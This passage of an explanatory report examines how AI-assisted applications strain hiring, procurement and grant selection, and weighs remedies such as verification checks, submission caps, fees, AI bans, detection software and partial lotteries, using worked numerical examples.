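If AI has made those applications useless, the shortlist is random and the interviews can only partly make up for it. If interviews have a validity of 0.42, interviewing ten people chosen at random from a hundred and hiring the best gives a gain of 0.65 standard deviations. Interviewing all hundred would give 1.05.

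Supervised tests take less staff time than interviews because one person can watch a roomful of applicants. TechSpot reports a ZipRecruiter survey from October 2026 in which around 70% of employers had moved skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out. These sessions let employers see again what people can do unaided, but they make applying harder for anyone who lives far away or looks after children. Some people also work badly while someone watches, which is one reason Hume preferred a take-home test. Live interviews in English may also penalise people from non-English-speaking countries. Cowgill and colleagues found that ChatGPT made this group's written pitches more informative.

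Some employers supervise applicants but let them use AI. Google has begun allowing its Gemini model in technical interviews to see how well people work with it, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026). Watching someone direct an AI agent could show whether they notice its mistakes, which a finished program doesn't show. This seems a promising way to measure the judgement that Rieseberg's team needs, but nobody seems to have published a validity figure for it.

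Track records are cheaper to use, and a chatbot can't easily alter a former client's account of the work. Years of experience predict almost nothing, while a scored questionnaire about what people have done is among the best predictors. However, applicants could ask a chatbot which answers score well. Records also disadvantage newcomers, as they did on Freelancer.com. An employer that relied on them would probably have missed the graduates who did so well at Anthropic.

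### Asking applicants to explain their work

A cheaper kind of interview asks applicants about what they have submitted. In *AI-assisted job applications move hiring's real test to the interview* (Wilson, 2026), Toronto recruiter Katie Dolgin gives the example of a résumé that claims the applicant cut a system's delays by 40%. Her favourite follow-up is "What did you try first that didn't work?" Someone who did the work can answer from memory, while someone who didn't has to invent a plausible failure on the spot. The question is therefore easier for the right applicant to answer, which is Spence's condition for an informative signal.

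This is a recruiter's opinion, and nobody seems to have measured how often such questions expose applicants who lack understanding. Applicants can also rehearse with a chatbot. In the recruiter model described earlier, a test that caught 80% of applicants who lacked understanding raised the share of good hires from 50% to 83%. If rehearsal lowered the catch rate to 40%, the share would be about 63%.

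Questions about each person's own work also make an interview less structured, and unstructured interviews have less than half the validity of structured ones. An employer could avoid much of this loss by asking everyone the same few questions about their own submissions, such as what failed first and what they would change, and marking the answers on one scale. The council could do the same with its cleaning firms, provided it questions the manager who would run the contract rather than the person who wrote the bid.

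### Facts that a model can't supply

Evaluators can also ask for information a chatbot doesn't have, such as how many trained cleaners a firm has near the schools. Bids would then differ more, even if every firm used the same tool. But a firm can invent a number, and answers can differ without being informative. Ten applicants to a university might describe ten different summers without revealing who will be a good student. Such questions help only if the answers are related to later performance and somebody can check them.

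The council could invite all ten firms to walk round one school and then ask what they would do differently there. A firm that has cleaned schools would notice more than one that has cleaned only offices, and a chatbot would have only the details of the visit that the firm gave it. The visit would be hardest for small firms, which may have nobody to spare for a morning.

Checking every claim is expensive for a buyer. Checking a random sample doesn't deter weak applicants much, because they have little chance of winning honestly. Suppose a poor firm has a 5% chance of winning with an honest bid and a 15% chance with a false claim, and the council throws out any bid in which it finds one. Lying still improves the firm's chances unless the council checks at least two thirds of all bids.

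The council would do better to check only the provisional winner before signing, and to go to the next firm if a claim is false. A false claim doesn't help a firm if the check exposes it, and the council often has to investigate only one bid. This is harder with a shortlist, because a false claim may already have pushed an honest applicant off it. Employers could keep the applications that just missed the list and return to them if somebody on it fails the check.

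Checking recovers only part of the lost information, because rewording alone can still change a ranking, as it did in Pappalardo's simulation. It also protects a buyer from errors that all the bids share, which better ranking alone doesn't. If all ten cleaning firms have taken the same out-of-date minimum wage from a chatbot, the council can find the mistake in every bid by looking up one number. The council could ask firms to list the facts their prices depend on, with a source for each, and check those first.

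### Marks for being different

Some evaluators might prefer to reward originality directly, for example by marking down entries that resemble others. In Raghavan's terms, this raises the penalty for duplication, which gives applicants a reason to move away from the chatbot's most common answer.

This makes sense in the slogan contest, where the buyer wants the text itself. Suppose slogan quality has a standard deviation of 15 points and a penalty lowers the correlation in quality between slogans from 0.75 to 0.25. The best of ten would then beat the average by 20 points instead of 11.5. The buyer gains as long as trying to be different lowers average quality by less than 8.5 points.

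People would have to judge what counts as different, though, because software that compares texts would reward anyone who asked the model to be original. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this request changed models' wording far more than their ideas.

In a tender or a job application, awarding marks for being different from rivals can make selection worse. The council wants to know which firm will clean best, and an unusual plan for sick cover isn't evidence of that. Suppose the ordinary quality mark has a validity of 0.42, and the council adds a difference mark with the same spread, half the weight and no relation to performance. The validity of the total falls to 0.38, so the council gets more varied bids but chooses between them slightly less well. A firm could also lose marks because its rivals had the same good idea.

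The council would gain more by putting its marks on the questions that separate firms. Suppose quality is worth 80 marks, divided equally between five questions, and price is worth 20. With chatbots, every firm gets full marks on four of the questions. On the fifth, about trained staff near the schools, Firm A, which is good but expensive, gets 90%, and Firm B, which is poor but cheap, gets 60%. A scores 4.8 marks more than B on that question, but B scores 6 more on price, so B wins. If the staffing question carried all 80 quality marks, A would score 24 more than B on it and win by 18.

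Buyers have to decide this before they publish the tender, because firms need to know the criteria when they write their bids. They can prepare much as Hume did when he used Opus 4 to find the starting point for his second test. The council could paste its draft questions into several chatbots, mark the answers as if they were bids, and drop or rewrite any question that gets full marks. It should also try the questions on a few people who run cleaning contracts, because a question that is too hard for a chatbot may also be too hard for good firms.

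## Limiting entries, policing AI use and drawing lots

Better questions don't reduce the number of answers evaluators have to read. People enter a competition if the prize multiplied by their chance of winning is worth more than the effort of writing. Suppose a funder offers one grant of £10,000 and all applicants are equally good. With n applicants, each has a one-in-n chance, worth £10,000 ÷ n. If a proposal takes £600 worth of time, people stop entering at about 17 applicants, but if a chatbot cuts that to £100, they stop at 100 applicants.

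In both cases the applicants together spend about as much on writing as the grant is worth. The slide deck *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* calls this the "Szilard point". It mentions a fellowship that drew at least 100 applications for one $25,000 award, so the applicants used up its whole value if each spent $250 worth of time. In the £10,000 example, the chatbot saves the applicants nothing overall, and the funder has six times as much to read.

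If the funder's reading time is fixed, each proposal gets less of it as entries increase. Suppose the variance of the error in a reviewer's mark doubles when the reading time per proposal halves, and equals the variance in quality when there are 50 entries. The selection-gain formula then gives these results for picking one winner.

| Entries | Correlation between marks and quality | Gain from picking the top mark |
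|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 1.60 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 1.23 |
| 400 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

The gain falls even when the extra entries are as good as the first ones and AI hasn't hidden anything about them. It falls faster if the extra entries are weaker. Evaluators can recover some of the gain by skimming every entry and then reading a few closely, but skimming relies on features that are quick to spot, such as polish or a famous university.

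### Caps on how much one person can send

In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead scientist to six applications per calendar year. The limit covers new proposals, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants. NIH (2025) explained that AI tools had allowed some scientists to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round, and expected the limit to affect relatively few people.

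A cap like this stops a few people from sending large numbers of applications but does little to limit applications from everyone else. Suppose 100 scientists send 40 applications each and 9,900 send two each, for a total of 23,800. A limit of six per person removes 3,400. If chatbots then lead the other 9,900 scientists to send three each, the funder gets 9,900 more applications, all within the limit.

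A tight cap can also improve the entries, because applicants have to choose which ideas to submit. Suppose 100 people each have three ideas. Without a cap, the funder reads 300 proposals. With a cap of one each, it reads 100, and the best of the 300 is still among them if everyone knows which of their own ideas is best. In practice, people will sometimes misjudge and hold back their best idea.

The first measured result of a new cap comes from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators have to check every submission, even though arXiv isn't a competition. On 1 October 2026 it limited each person to two submissions a month, on top of an older limit of three under consideration at once. Rejected papers count towards the two, according to 闻 (2026). Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the rule a stopgap while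 arXiv works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending many poor papers, which could delay good papers by days or weeks.

Submissions rose anyway, from 40,363 in September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has an extra day, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Submissions had doubled in two years, growing nearly 3% a month, so the cap may have slowed growth a little, though one month of data isn't enough to tell.

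The rule counts only the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. A cap on each lead scientist's applications, like the one at NIH, is harder to avoid this way, although a laboratory could still list a colleague as the lead.

### Caps on institutions

Funders can instead limit how many applications each university submits and let it choose which ones. Salmon (2026) describes two recent UKRI calls of this kind in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*. One based each institution's limit on its number of research staff, and the other let each organisation lead only one application. UKRI plans to use such limits more often, and has said that every call will state in advance whether they apply. It can't always know this, so its current call for policy fellowships warns that it may start to limit applications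 if too many people apply.

Limiting entries sharply cuts the funder's reading but moves much of the work to universities, which have to run their own competitions. An earlier review of peer review for UKRI, which Salmon quotes, warned that some universities are less experienced at selection and may choose badly.

A university has an advantage over the funder because it knows its own staff and can ask an applicant whether the idea is really hers and whether she can carry it out. But it also wants to win, so it will tend to put forward the proposals that look most like previous winners. Qian and colleagues found that proposals with more AI involvement were already closer to the previous year's awards, so a university that screens this way could reinforce the effect.

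### Fees, reviewing duties and tokens

A fee makes entering expensive again and can deter weak applicants more than strong ones. Suppose strong applicants have a 5% chance of winning a £10,000 grant and weak ones have a 1% chance. Applying is then worth £500 on average to a strong applicant and £100 to a weak one, so a £150 fee would deter only the weak ones.

That works because the reviewers can still partly tell the two groups apart. If chatbots make the proposals indistinguishable, everyone has the same chance, say 3%, and applying is worth £300 to each applicant. A £150 fee then deters nobody, while a £400 fee deters everybody. So a fee can reduce the number of applications but can't replace the information reviewers have lost. It also shuts out strong applicants who can't afford £150.

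Funders can instead require applicants to spend time reviewing. UKRI is increasing its use of distributed peer review, in which the applicants to a call assess each other's proposals, after what UKRI describes as promising trials by two of its research councils. If every applicant has to review ten others, a thousand applications bring ten thousand reviews, so the reading time per application no longer shrinks as the pool grows. Someone who sends a careless application still has to do ten reviews. However, applicants are judging their rivals, and they can get a chatbot to do the reviewing for them.

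Tokens limit how often an applicant can show special interest without limiting how often she can apply. The American Economic Association, whose website lists jobs for new economics PhDs, lets each jobseeker send a signal of interest to two employers. These signals replace some of the information employers used to get from tailored letters. An applicant can now tailor eighty letters in an afternoon, but she can still send only two signals, so employers can infer from them where she would most like to work, though not how good she is. The 78 employers who get no signal may assume she isn't interested.

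Tokens are equally scarce for rich and poor applicants, which makes them fairer than fees. But somebody has to issue and count them, so they suit a market with one central website. A council that runs its own tender can't stop a firm from telling every other council that it is just as keen on their tenders.

### Bans and disclosure

NIH's 2025 notice also bans proposals if AI "substantially developed" them or any section of them, and NIH won't treat such proposals as the applicant's own ideas. The notice doesn't define "substantially". If NIH detects a violation after making an award, it may refer the case for a research misconduct inquiry, withhold future grants or end the current one. At least one university now asks its scientists to certify that they have complied, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

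Anthropic's rules on AI use depend on the hiring stage. *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) asks applicants to write the first draft of their application themselves, then lets them refine it with Claude, the company's model. Anthropic forbids AI in take-home tests and live interviews unless it states otherwise, as it did for Hume's performance test. Applicants may use Claude to explain something they did, but not to make up experience.

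This is a sensible rule because it lets AI repair clumsy writing while leaving the applicant to supply the facts. But Anthropic can't see who wrote a first draft, and Abbas Nejad and colleagues found that recruiters do no better than chance at guessing which letters involved AI.

An unenforced ban on AI use can be worse than no ban. In the earlier example of a hundred applicants, the only one with a chatbot gained so much because the others wrote their own letters. If ninety-nine applicants obey a ban and one ignores it, that applicant gains the same advantage over the others.

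The UK government's procurement note avoids this problem by allowing bidders to use AI. Buyers can use its sample question to ask whether a firm used AI tools and checked the answers for accuracy. They are not allowed to score the reply, so honest firms lose no marks by admitting they used AI. Where AI use adds risk, the government suggests that buyers follow up with site visits, clarification questions or presentations. It also tells them to expect more bids and possibly allow more time.

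Disclosure therefore mainly helps show what needs checking. If four of the council's ten cleaning firms say that the same chatbot worked out their staffing costs, the council has a reason to check the wage figure in all four bids. The council can't tell from these answers which firm is best, and a firm can tick the box without having checked anything.

### Detection software

A funder that wants to enforce a ban needs some way of spotting AI text, and early detectors did this poorly and unfairly. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on essays that people had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays, but they made very few such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Such detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people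 writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words.

Some newer detectors are much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. The best, Pangram, made almost no errors in either direction, even on passages of 50 words or fewer. All three commercial products beat the open-source one, so accuracy depends heavily on the tool. NIH says it uses the latest detection technology, but its notice doesn't name a product or give error rates.

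Many real applications mix human and AI writing, which makes them harder to judge. A detector might estimate that AI wrote a third of a proposal, but somebody still has to decide whether a third is "substantial". If the scientist asked a chatbot to tidy her English, the ideas may still be entirely hers.

Even a good detector can produce many false accusations if few applicants break a ban on AI use. The table assumes 1,000 applications and a detector that catches 90% of those that break the ban.

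| Applications that break the ban | Honest ones wrongly flagged | Rule-breakers flagged | Honest applicants flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 2% | 1% | 18 | 10 | 35% |
| 10% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 10% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 50% | 1% | 450 | 5 | 1% |

Flags are more trustworthy when many applicants break the rule, but in the last row the funder would have to reject almost half its applications. When most applicants are honest, a flag is only a reason to investigate further.

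Even a small difference in error rates can lead a detector to wrongly flag more people from a smaller group than from a larger one. In the row with nine honest applicants flagged, suppose that 200 of the 900 honest applicants write English as a second language, and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of them but 1% of the others. It then flags ten people from the smaller group and seven from the larger. Cowgill and colleagues' experiment suggests that evaluators may gain from letting people from non-English-speaking countries use AI, so a ban enforced with such a detector could hurt these applicants both by denying them AI and by wrongly flagging them more often.

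The risk of a false flag grows with repeated use. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest proposals, a scientist who submits six honest proposals a year for ten years has a 45% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the errors are independent. If the detector reacts to something in her style, it may flag her repeatedly while never flagging most of her colleagues, and she will have the same trouble with every funder that uses it.

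### Drawing lots among the good ones

Some funders have concluded that reviewers can't rank proposals finely enough, with or without AI, and have started to draw lots. They usually hold a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak entries and a draw decides among those they can't rank.

Reviewers at the Swiss National Science Foundation grade proposals from A to D. The best and worst are easy to identify, but the rest form what its former statistician Rachel Heyard calls a cloud of B proposals, according to 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026). Heyard helped build a model that gives each proposal a range of possible ranks instead of a single one. Since 2022, the panel has been able to draw lots among proposals whose ranges cross the funding line, or reject them all.

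There is good evidence that marks near a cutoff mean little. In a 2018 study, 43 reviewers scored the same 25 NIH applications and barely agreed. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* reports that in Australia 9% of proposals always won funding, 61% never did and 29% sometimes did, depending on the reviewers.

Drawing lots loses little quality when reviewers can barely tell the remaining proposals apart. Suppose ten proposals compete for the last five grants, and within that group the reviewers' marks have a correlation of 0.2 with true quality. Funding the five with the highest marks, rather than drawing lots, would raise the average quality of the funded proposals by about 0.15 of the group's standard deviation. That gain may not justify another day of discussion. As AI brings marks closer together, more proposals will be this hard to separate, as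 seems to have happened in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

Some funders have gone further than the Swiss. According to *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026), New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded one type of grant, worth NZ$150,000, by drawing lots among all proposals that pass a quality check since 2013. A German foundation that supports innovation in universities draws lots first, and only the applicants drawn may write a full application.

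### What happened in the trials

In 2022 the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, began a trial of drawing lots for grants of up to £10,000. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and a draw decides among the roughly 60% that pass. British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028.

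Nearly all of this change came from who applied. The gap between the share of applications and the share of awards was two percentage points both before and after. A draw treats everyone alike, so any remaining gap comes from the quality check or from chance.

Applications also rose, from about 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round. ChatGPT appeared in the same year as the lottery, so some of the increase might have happened without the draw. To allow for this, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships and estimated that the lottery added about 500 applicants a year. The comparison isn't perfect, because chatbots may affect a short application form more than a long one. Still, it suggests that a draw attracts people who used to think they had no chance, which is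 good for fairness but makes it harder to cut the number of entries.

A draw at the end saves little work because reviewers still have to read everything. Funders who had tried one told Times Higher Education that the savings were "negligible" (*Reputation risks of lotteries for research grants inhibit funders*, 2021). The German scheme that draws lots first cut the estimated cost of its process by about 68%, and women's share of its grants rose from 38% to about 47%.

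The Academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education that rejected applicants accept a draw more readily (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025).

### Objections to lotteries

A common objection is that a draw may miss brilliant ideas. Krach, one of the researchers who studied the German scheme, accepts in Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* that this could happen when drawing 500 out of 5,000 people. His colleague Luebber replies that hardly any data show that reviewers are better at finding such ideas. Katalin Karikó, whose work on messenger RNA later led to vaccines, was once the only person turned down by a scheme with seven applicants and six places, but one case doesn't show how often reviewers miss such people.

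Philosophers of science object that a project's value depends on how it fits with existing methods and open questions, and that drawing lots leaves out experts' judgement of that fit. This is a strong objection to drawing lots before expert review. It is weaker against the Swiss method, where lots are drawn between projects that experts have already judged and found equal.

AI can make weak entries harder to screen out, a problem the early trials didn't face. A lottery among all qualified entries depends entirely on the quality check to exclude them. Suppose half the applicants are strong, and the check passes 90% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones. About 82% of the winners will then be strong. If chatbots raise the weak applicants' pass rate to 60%, the share of strong winners falls to 60%. The draw can't correct for this, because it gives a proposal that barely passed the same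 chance as an outstanding one.

In a lottery, someone who sends ten passable proposals has ten times the chance of someone who sends one good one. If proposals take almost no effort to write, a funder that draws lots also needs to cap the number of entries per applicant.

### Randomising when everyone uses the same algorithm

These arguments all concern what one funder gains or loses. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) focuses more on the people an algorithm rejects, especially those it rejects everywhere they apply.

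Jain and colleagues start from the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have a claim to something scarce, such as a kidney or a job, even when they don't get it. If one patient's claim is slightly stronger than another's, always choosing the first gives the second no chance at all, which seems out of proportion to the difference. Broome proposes a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims get better odds. Jain and colleagues add that an algorithm only estimates the strength of a claim, so a small difference in scores may not reflect a real difference in claims.

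Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objected that this could be very unfair when one claim is far stronger, for example if one patient would die without a medicine and another would only lose a finger. Jain and colleagues accept this objection and propose a partial lottery. An employer with 20 interview places might give ten to the highest scorers and draw the other ten from the next 20 people, with better odds for higher scores.

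In their simulations, which place a quarter of all applicants, the partial draw lowered the expected quality of those chosen by about 2%. With three or more decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20%. They also tested the draw on Swiss records of unemployed people, aiming to identify those who would stay out of work for a year. Of the quarter with the highest predicted risk, about 63% did. Selecting people by partial draw instead lowered that figure by less than one percentage point.

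Drawing lots helps when each employer holds its own draw. Someone whom a shared algorithm ranks just below the cutoff at ten employers gets no interviews, but if each employer gives her an even chance in a separate draw, she is almost certain to get at least one. Lotteries are unnecessary when employers judge independently, because their judgments already differ by accident. This is why separate scores did so well in Peng and Garg's model. Jain and colleagues don't think human inconsistency is a good enough substitute for a lottery, because bias can make people err against the same groups.

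Their argument covers only scarce goods that people compete for. They reject lotteries in criminal trials, where each defendant deserves a separate judgement of the facts.

### Questions that aren't ready to compete

A lottery helps only people who have something to enter. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two researchers who want to study AI news systems. One works on a widely used English-language system and already has data and early results. The other works on a language with few speakers that has no dataset. Reviewers will reasonably find the first project more feasible, so the lack of past research on the second language keeps it poorly studied.

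They expect AI to make this worse by pushing reviewers towards early results and track records, which depend on earlier funding. They cite a Dutch study of young scientists who scored just above or just below a funding line. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. The study is also a good argument for drawing lots at the line, since small differences in scores had large effects on careers.

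Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty they resolve. The second researcher might ask for money to find out whether a newspaper will share its archive. Either answer would be useful, and a "yes" would give her evidence for a full proposal that a chatbot couldn't have written. Trattner and LaRosa also want universities to support such work and be accountable for its results.

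The idea would be cheap to try, because a wrong choice wastes little money. But people would apply for these grants in writing too, and chatbots raise the number of entries most in competitions with small prizes and short forms. Funders would probably need to limit the grants to people who don't yet have data or partners, which is hard to check.

### Which problem each rule repairs

| Rule | Number of entries | Lost information | Sameness | Who bears most of the cost |
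|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per person | Falls if many people exceed the cap | Recovers a little, if people know their best entry | No change | People with many good ideas |
| Cap per institution | Falls sharply | Depends on the institution's judgement | Could rise | Universities and the staff they turn down |
| Fee | Falls | Recovers little | No change | Applicants with little money |
| Interest tokens | May not change | Recovers interest but not ability | No change | Applicants, who must pass over other employers |
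| Ban on AI | Falls if people obey | Recovers if people obey | Falls if people obey | Honest applicants |
| Disclosure | No change | Shows what to check | Can reveal shared tools | Evaluators who do the checking |
| Draw after a quality check | Can rise | Doesn't recover | No change in the entries | Applicants whom reviewers would have ranked just above the line |
| Draw before full applications | Fewer full applications | Doesn't recover | No change in the entries | Strong applicants who lose the draw |

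Most of these rules deal with the number of entries, and only a ban on AI that people obey would make the entries less alike. The council with forty schools to clean has ten bids, few enough for its evaluators to read properly, so a cap or a fee would only discourage firms from bidding.
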